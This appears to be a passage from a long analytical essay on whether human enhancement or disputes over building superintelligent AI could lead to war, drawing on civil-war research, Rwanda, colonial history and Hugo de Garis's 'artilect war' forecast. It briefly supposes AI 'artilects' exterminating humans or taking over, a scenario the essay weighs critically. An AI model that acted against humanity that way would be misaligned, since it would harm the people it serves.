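Bostrom gives two reasons why enhanced and unenhanced humans wouldn't attack each other. First, he expects a continuum of enhancement rather than two separate species. Second, the tallest 90% of people could already band together and kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. He takes this as a sign that a well-organised society can hold together even though it contains many such possible coalitions.

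Height is a poor comparison, because hardly anyone thinks of being tall as belonging to a group. Unlike tall people, enhanced people could have their own schools, newspapers and political parties, and could prove their membership with a certificate from a clinic.

The comparison does suggest, though, that a continuous range of abilities could protect unenhanced people. If the tallest nine-tenths killed the shortest tenth, people just above the line would find themselves in the new shortest tenth. After seven such purges, fewer than half the population would be left. Anyone near the line therefore has good reason to stop the first one. People with small enhancements would have the same reason to defend people with none. A wide gap in ability would remove this protection, because someone with an IQ of 160 needn't worry much about a line at 130.

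Kornienko looks at groups whose members already have extraordinary abilities. Academic mathematicians reason far better than most people, and professional basketball players are far taller and stronger. Members of each group have plenty of chances to meet one another, but neither group has produced a supremacist movement. She adds that people in today's supremacist movements tend to be poor and badly educated. This suggests that resentful unenhanced people might be more likely to become violent than enhanced people.

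Her examples are reassuring about talented people, but mathematicians don't usually inherit their position or marry only each other. Aristocrats and slaveholders are a better guide to how enhanced families might behave after keeping to themselves for several generations, because they inherited their position and many of them believed they were naturally superior.

The first enhanced generation would be very different from an aristocracy, because every child from an edited embryo would have two unenhanced parents, unless the parents had enhanced themselves in some other way. People who wanted to attack these children would have to fight their families, and the children would grow up loving members of the group they might otherwise despise. Ethnic groups seldom have this protection, because children usually belong to the same group as at least one of their parents. The protection would weaken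 once enhanced people had children mainly with each other.

### Unequal groups and civil war

Political scientists have studied violence between unequal groups mostly by looking at ethnic groups. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, asked whether a group is more likely to take part in a rebellion if it is much richer or poorer than the rest of its country. They combined maps of where groups live with estimates of local economic output in 1990 to estimate each group's average income. They also recorded whether each group had any share of executive power, such as cabinet posts or senior army ranks.

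Their data cover 1991 to 2005. Over 6,438 group-years (one group observed for one year), groups entered 52 new conflicts, or less than one per hundred group-years. If that rate stayed constant, a group would have about a one in three chance of entering at least one conflict in 50 years.

Both rich and poor groups fought more often than groups near the average. For their main estimates, Cederman and colleagues left out groups of fewer than half a million people, whose incomes were hard to measure. This reduced the sample to 3,967 group-years and 42 conflicts. Let *g* be the group's average income, *G* the country's, and *E* equal 1 if the group has no share of executive power and 0 if it has some. Compared with a group that has average income and some power, the odds of a new conflict in any year are multiplied by

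$$e^{1.73\,[\ln(g/G)]^2 + 1.17E}$$

The squared logarithm treats a group with twice the average income in the same way as one with half. The formula gives these figures:

| Group's income compared with the average | With some power | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 3.2 |
| Two-thirds, or one and a half times | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Half, or twice | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| A third, or three times | 8.1 | 26 |

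Exclusion from power is therefore associated with about as large an increase in risk as a fairly extreme income gap. The last row is uncertain, because few groups are that rich or poor and the whole estimate depends on 42 conflicts. When Cederman and colleagues removed some of the most extreme groups, the effect of inequality weakened but didn't disappear. The evidence is also stronger for poor groups than for rich ones.

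These results support Bostrom's argument if he is right that enhancement would spread people out along a continuum. Earlier studies had found no clear link between civil war and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality between individuals. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, argue that such measures miss political exclusion and inequality between groups. An enhancement that created a continuum would mostly add inequality between individuals, while one that split people into two groups would add inequality between groups, which seems to be the kind that matters for war.

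Richer countries also had fewer conflicts. In the same model, doubling a country's average income cuts the odds of conflict by about 45%. Countries that could afford widespread enhancement would probably be rich, so they might start with a lower risk than most countries in the data.

*Triangulating horizontal inequality* (Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann, 2015) acknowledges that researchers still disagree about whether inequality between groups causes war, partly because such inequality is hard to measure. The study also covers only part of what Annas and colleagues feared. It counts rebellions against a government and leaves out groups that monopolise or dominate the government, because they can't rebel against themselves. If enhanced people ran a country and enslaved everyone else, the study would record a conflict only if the victims organised and fought back.

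### Why neighbouring groups rarely fight

In 1996 Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin compared the number of violent conflicts between ethnic groups in Africa with the number of pairs of groups that could have fought. Only a tiny fraction of those pairs had fought. Newspapers report the fighting and ignore the pairs at peace, so readers easily get the impression that ethnic violence is normal.

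Fearon and Laitin described two ways groups could keep the peace without trusting each other. People may avoid quarrels with members of the other group because they know one could quickly turn into general fighting. Or each group may punish its own troublemakers, so the other has no need to retaliate. For example, a guild may expel a trader who cheats a customer from the other group, to keep its remaining customers.

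Both methods could fail if one group were much more capable. Fear of general fighting restrains enhanced people only if unenhanced people could hurt them. An enhanced guild would have little reason to expel a member who cheated unenhanced customers if it no longer needed their business. A gap of seven IQ points would cause neither problem, because the two groups could still hurt each other and would still need each other's business. Both problems would probably arise with emulated minds that ran a thousand times faster than human brains.

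### What comes before genocide

Rebellion and mass killing have different causes. The political scientist Barbara Harff studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder followed in 35 of them. The risk was higher in countries that had suffered greater political upheaval or an earlier genocide, had an autocratic government, or had little foreign trade. It was also higher if the ruling elite came mainly from an ethnic minority or held an ideology that excluded some people from the community.

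Enhanced people could meet the last two conditions. They might form a small ruling elite, and a belief that they were post-persons with a higher moral status would give them a convenient ideology. But Harff's results suggest that such beliefs are much more dangerous in an autocracy that has just survived a coup than in a stable democracy. Because she compared only countries already in crisis, her study can't show how often an elite with such an ideology would cause a crisis.

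The Rwandan genocide suggests that a continuum of abilities between enhanced and unenhanced people might not prevent violence. Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language, lived among each other and often intermarried, but Belgian colonial officials had assigned each person to one group and printed it on identity cards. In 1994 militias checked those cards at roadblocks, and within about a hundred days the killers had murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. A government could divide people just as sharply by whether their parents had used an embryo clinic, even if their abilities overlapped almost completely.

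The killers also acted partly out of fear, or at least spread it to recruit others. Tutsi kings and chiefs had once ruled much of the country, and extremist broadcasters warned that Tutsi rebels would bring that rule back. A peace agreement signed in 1993 would have given the rebels posts in the government and a large share of the army, so Hutu extremists were running out of time to prevent this. This resembles the second half of Annas and colleagues' prediction, in which ordinary people attack posthumans before posthumans can enslave them. It also shows that such fear can do great damage even when the people feared are neighbours with no unusual abilities.

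### Neanderthals

Modern humans have met another human species before. Neanderthals went extinct around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into their regions. Kornienko reports that researchers have found no substantial evidence of enough violence to have contributed much to their extinction. The leading explanations are that Neanderthals adapted less well to a changing climate, competed with modern humans for resources and merged with them. All modern populations outside Africa still carry some Neanderthal DNA.

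Competition could have done this without any fighting, and too slowly for anyone living through it to notice much change. A population of 10,000 that shrank by 2% each generation would fall below 100 after about 230 generations, or nearly 6,000 years.

The lack of evidence for massacres is only weak evidence against them. Archaeologists have few Neanderthal skeletons, and a spear wound that missed the bone would leave no trace after 40,000 years. Neanderthals and modern humans also met in small bands, without courts or armies, and researchers still argue about how different their abilities were. Their history does show that a population can disappear without a war. For unenhanced people, the cause would matter a great deal. Few people would count it as a disaster if the unenhanced disappeared because their children chose to enhance themselves, but it would be one if they disappeared because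 they could no longer afford food.

### Colonial conquest

Colonial history gives better evidence that a large technological advantage can lead to violence. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 soldiers. Bailey argued in The New Atlantis that technologically superior groups commonly wiped out others for most of history, but that liberal institutions have increasingly restrained them. But Britain already had a parliament, independent courts and a vote for most men in 1898. These institutions didn't protect the Sudanese, who weren't citizens and couldn't vote in British elections.

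The Cherokee had some protection under American law and still lost their land. They had treaties with the United States and a written constitution. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee west. Thousands died in the removal. The court had no troops to enforce its ruling, and the Cherokee couldn't vote out the politicians who controlled the soldiers. Bostrom's argument about law is therefore stronger for unenhanced people who keep their votes than for those who have only legal rights.

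Technology was rarely enough by itself. The Spaniards who defeated the Aztecs numbered in the hundreds at first and relied on tens of thousands of local allies, while smallpox killed many of their opponents. Enhanced people might similarly find unenhanced allies with their own grievances. The weaker side could also buy the stronger side's weapons. Ethiopia imported large numbers of modern rifles and defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Unenhanced people could catch up in the same way if the advantage came from a drug or an implant, but an edit that works only in embryos wouldn't help an adult.

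These conquerors came from overseas or were settlers who wanted more land, and most had no relatives among the people they attacked. Enhanced people would already live in the country and own part of it. So colonial history is a better guide to how posthumans might behave if they returned after settling elsewhere than to how an enhanced doctor would treat her patients.

### What would make violence more likely?

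A sharp boundary between the groups would make it much easier for leaders to recruit followers and identify enemies. The boundary doesn't have to match a real difference in ability, as Rwanda's ethnic identity cards showed. Keeping enhancement clinics' records private would therefore make persecution harder, at least while the gap in ability was small.

Exclusion from power is harder to avoid, because measures against one danger can create another. Suppose unenhanced voters fear that enhanced people will take over the courts and the army, and ban them from both. The country would then have a rich, capable minority with no share of power. By Cederman and colleagues' estimates, a group with twice the average income has about three times the odds of entering a conflict if it is shut out. Reserving some posts for unenhanced people would be safer, since both groups would keep a share of power.

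Segregation would weaken family ties and give each group a territory to fight over. Cederman and colleagues found that inequality was linked mainly to conflicts over territory, such as attempts to secede. Slovenia and Croatia, two of the richest parts of Yugoslavia, declared independence in 1991. Slovenia had few residents from other Yugoslav groups, and its war lasted ten days and killed fewer than a hundred people. The war in Croatia, which had a large Serb minority, lasted four years and killed thousands. An enhanced region might also secede with little bloodshed if almost everyone in it agreed. Secession would be much more dangerous if many unenhanced people lived there and feared what would happen to them.

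Any of these tensions could lead to an attack if one group feared it was losing its chance to act, for the reasons that bargaining models give. How quickly it lost that chance would depend on the technology. Suppose 80% of babies are enhanced starting in a given year, everyone votes from 18 and lives to 80, and the birth rate stays constant. Enhanced people would become a majority of voters after about 57 years. Unenhanced people could use that time to write protections into the constitution and see whether their enhanced grandchildren respected them. If 80% of adults instead got implants at a steady rate over five years, enhanced people would become a majority of voters in a little over three years, and anyone who feared them would have less than one parliamentary term to decide whether to trust them.

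## Would people go to war over whether to build successors at all?

People who fear successors could try to stop anyone from building them, and the builders might fight back. De Garis has been predicting a war over artilects, or artificial intellects, since 1989. He expects it late this century, with billions of deaths, nearly all caused by other humans. He told Vice that he rejects the "Terminator scenario" of humans against machines, because he thinks people will become alarmed before the machines get really smart.

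De Garis spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains. In *The Coming Artilect War*, an article that a blog reposted in 2012, he admits that he is on the builders' side in private but ambivalent in public.

### The three camps

*The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper by de Garis, divides humanity into Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs. Cosmists want to build artilects, or godlike machines. They think an 80-year human life is puny in a universe billions of years old, and they treat building gods as a religion for scientists. Terrans oppose this because artilects might one day exterminate humans as pests, and the only way to eliminate that risk is never to build them. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

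Some Cyborgs hope to end the quarrel by having everyone become an artilect, which would leave nobody to object. In a book draft also titled *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) calls this naive, because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. He imagines a mother who adds a grain of computing material to her newborn's brain. Nearly all the child's thinking would then take place in the grain, and a Terran would say that she had killed her baby. Cyborgs who looked human would also frighten Terrans more, because Terrans couldn't easily identify them.

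In the 2008 version, household robots get cleverer every year until people panic. Political parties form around the three positions, and extremists burn robot factories and assassinate the heads of companies. The Terrans then seize a world government in a coup and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs, who have prepared for this and strike back.

De Garis has told the story in several ways:

| | Written in 1989 | Book draft, 2001 | Conference paper, 2008 |
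|---|---|---|---|
| Camps | Cosmists and "Terras" | Cosmists and Terrans, with Cyborgs as the Cosmists' allies | Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs |
| How fighting starts | He doesn't say | Terrans discover a secret Cosmist colony on an asteroid | Terrans stage a coup and a purge |
| Who opposes the Terrans | The Cosmists, without details | A few hundred colonists with a secret weapon | Cosmists with their own military |
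| Deaths | No figure | Billions | Billions |

In the 1989 paper, de Garis still thought a world government might prevent the war by enforcing a moratorium, or the Cosmists might avoid it by emigrating to a distant planet. By 2001 he was lying awake at night, trying and failing to think of a realistic way to avoid the war.

The weakest step in the later versions is how the Cosmists get their weapons. In the 2001 draft, de Garis expects every country to turn Terran eventually. The Cosmists would then be fugitives, posing as asteroid miners or a religious order while they developed something like an engineered plague. He supposes they could do this because they would include some of the richest and cleverest people alive, but he labels this part speculation. Without such a weapon, the war would be a police operation by all the world's governments against a few hundred people.

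### Where the billions come from

De Garis gets his death toll by extending a graph of deaths in major wars to the late twenty-first century. The graph shows 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. He also says political violence killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century (200 to 300 million in the reposted article), but the forecast doesn't depend on this figure.

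The estimate depends on whether deaths grow exponentially or linearly. If they grew by a constant percentage from 1 million in 1815 to between 50 and 100 million in 1945, the same rate gives about 4 to 17 billion by 2090. The top of that range is more people than are alive today. A straight line through the same points gives only about 100 to 210 million.

Three wars are too few to choose between these curves, and adding another war makes the trend less clear. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, reaching the First World War's death toll half a century earlier. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

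The political scientist Bear Braumoeller estimated how often wars of different sizes occur instead of extending a trend. *Can a war cause human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his estimates that a given war has a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least eight billion people. A curve through those two points puts the chance of a war killing a billion people at about 1 in 1,000. This is also an extrapolation, since no war has come close to that size, and it applies to an average war, which isn't fought over human extinction. But it suggests that what de Garis calls gigadeath would be an extreme outcome of a major war rather than the normal one.

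Still, a large nuclear war could probably already kill billions, so the death toll isn't absurd. It is much harder to explain why anyone with nuclear weapons would use them over whether to build successors.

### Would the Terrans strike first?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said that the Terrans would easily lose a war against the other groups, because the artilects' side would be far more intelligent. De Garis answers that this is why the Terrans would attack early, while the two sides were still about equally intelligent, which makes this another commitment problem.

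He adds that Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of human lives. Suppose a strike kills *D* people out of a population of *N* and removes all danger from artilects. If *p* is the chance that artilects would otherwise kill everyone, the strike saves lives on average when

$$p > \frac{D}{N}$$

With eight billion people alive, a purge that killed four million would pass this test if *p* were above 0.05%, but a war that killed four billion would pass only if *p* were above 50%. So a Terran who believed de Garis's forecast of the death toll would have much less reason to start the war.

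This wouldn't deter everyone. A Terran who also counted everyone who might be born in future could accept four billion deaths to avoid even a small chance of extinction. Some Cosmists would reason just as recklessly, since de Garis expects them to value one artilect as highly as a trillion trillion humans. Leaders also misjudge how wars will go. Many who went to war in 1914 expected a short one, and de Garis's Terrans plan a quick purge. But his prediction of billions of deaths holds only if both camps are led by fanatics or by people who badly underestimate each other.

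### What the critics dispute

In *Why robots won't rule the world*, the roboticist Chris Malcolm (2000) was surprised that so many well-educated people took the idea of a robot takeover seriously. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of an older Wikipedia article, Malcolm described de Garis's scenario as "entertaining science fiction horror stories". If he is right that robots can't take over, Terrans have nothing to fear. But they might still fight if enough people believed in the danger, as Malcolm complained that many did.

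Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics researcher, called the forecast a "hellish nightmare" of the kind seen in films, according to the same article. In The Engineer's *Cyborg pioneer Professor Kevin Warwick*, he says the dangers of the Terminator scenario are real, though people sometimes count him among the sceptics. De Garis once asked him which camp he belonged to, and Warwick said he was against building artilects. De Garis felt a shiver because the answer reminded him of how the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks had begun with an intellectual disagreement and ended in a civil war.

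Warwick's answer also fits the theory poorly. He had electronics implanted in his own body and predicted that people would become cyborgs, yet he opposed artilects. De Garis expects Terrans to treat cyborgs as enemies, but Warwick would be both a Terran and a cyborg.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, sees old religious ideas in forecasts like these. He compares them with ancient Jewish and Christian texts in which God defeats evil and gives the faithful glorified bodies in a new kingdom. In the modern version, evolution defeats the limits of the body, and people live forever as software. He mainly discusses Moravec and Kurzweil, but he cites de Garis in support of several points, including the idea that the rise of superintelligent machines may be built into the laws of physics. In a 2026 essay for the Social Science Research Council,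 Ruby Thelot finds a similar pattern in current stories about AI, in which a period of upheaval comes before a new Eden.

Geraci points out in *Engineering Prophecies* that no apocalyptic vision has come true. This is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who is sure how history will end, though it doesn't show that a particular machine is impossible. It also does little to rule out a war. The leader of the Taiping Rebellion believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, and his war was deadly even though his heavenly kingdom never came. If Cosmism became a religion, as de Garis both hopes and fears, its followers might be more willing to kill for it.

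Other critics have doubted his sincerity, though his motives don't affect whether the forecast is right. In an email about de Garis and the computer scientist Bill Joy, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that they seemed to enjoy acting concerned on television, and that he saw no sign that they cared about preventing the disasters they foresaw. De Garis was keen on publicity. He helped found a small film company, Artilect Productions, and Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, reports that he was advising a Hollywood film and expected it to help make the issue mainstream by 2014. He said he wanted to warn people, and a film would reach more of them than a book.

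### Why people might not divide into two camps

De Garis often ended his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually 40% to 60% did. He took this as a sign that the dispute would be especially bitter.

People who attend a talk on godlike machines aren't typical of the public, and de Garis let them answer only yes or no. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence for now, offered more choices in a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults. In that poll, 64% said superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. De Garis also wrote in 2001 that most people would side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove". If so, the Terrans would be a large majority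 rather than one of two equal camps.

A third option is for countries to agree on a limit to machine intelligence. De Garis calls the decision binary, but he also describes the United Nations trying to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. He expects some countries to refuse at first. Japan, for example, might depend so heavily on its robot industry that it couldn't afford to stop while China or Korea carried on. He also worries that people could build the banned machines secretly in their basements, so that democracies would have to spy on their citizens to enforce the ban.

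Today's most capable AI systems need data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, which governments can find much more easily than a basement laboratory. That should make a limit easier to enforce than he feared, at least until better methods need less hardware. Governments could also license large projects, slow them down or require safety tests first. Someone who wants superintelligence in 2060 and someone who never wants it could both vote for a pause in 2027.

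### The politics of 2025 and 2026

Some people openly welcome replacement. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, wrote in 2023 that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". De Garis had put it more strongly, saying it would be a "cosmic tragedy" never to build artilects. But someone who thinks succession is inevitable has little reason to start a war for it.

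On the other side, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 that begins, "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Because the statement would allow development under those conditions, its signatories weren't all Terrans in de Garis's sense. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama and Joe Biden. An alliance like this could grow into a new party, but for now its members disagree about nearly everything else, so it would be hard to turn them into one side of a civil war.

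Much of the dispute is among the people building AI. In July 2026, employees signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Both men run companies that are trying to build more capable AI, so they don't fit either camp, and their mixed feelings resemble de Garis's own.

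De Garis got the politics partly wrong. In his 2001 scenario, a frightened public forces politicians to restrain an industry that wants to keep going. But in September 2026, the heads of two leading companies asked for a slower pace, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". De Garis's 1989 paper is a better guide. In it, he predicted that military powers would refuse to stop because they feared the other side would build smarter "soldier robots".

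The two sides have mostly fought with money and laws. In 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Both sides still expect to settle the matter through elections, and none of this looks much like preparation for a purge.

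There has been some violence as well. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a man who had belonged to a protest group allegedly threatened to harm them. In April 2026, police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home. De Garis predicted attacks on the heads of AI companies, so these events count somewhat in his favour. But a lone attacker can kill a few people at most, and the war De Garis describes would require an organised movement with an army. Since he doesn't expect that war until late in the century, a mostly peaceful 2026 isn't strong evidence against him either.

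Governments are more likely than either movement to turn the dispute into a large war, because they already have the weapons. In *Time* in 2023, Yudkowsky argued for an international moratorium on large AI training runs and wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted governments to do this under a treaty, and he has opposed violence by individuals. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would probably sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, if necessary by attacking the rival's data centres.

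An attack by one nuclear power on another's data centres could lead to de Garis's death toll even if both governments wanted to build superintelligence and disagreed only about who should get there first. De Garis compares the dispute he expects over whether to build it with the one between capitalism and communism. That dispute divided much of the world into armed camps, and millions died in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere. But the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war for more than forty years, largely because each expected the other to retaliate.
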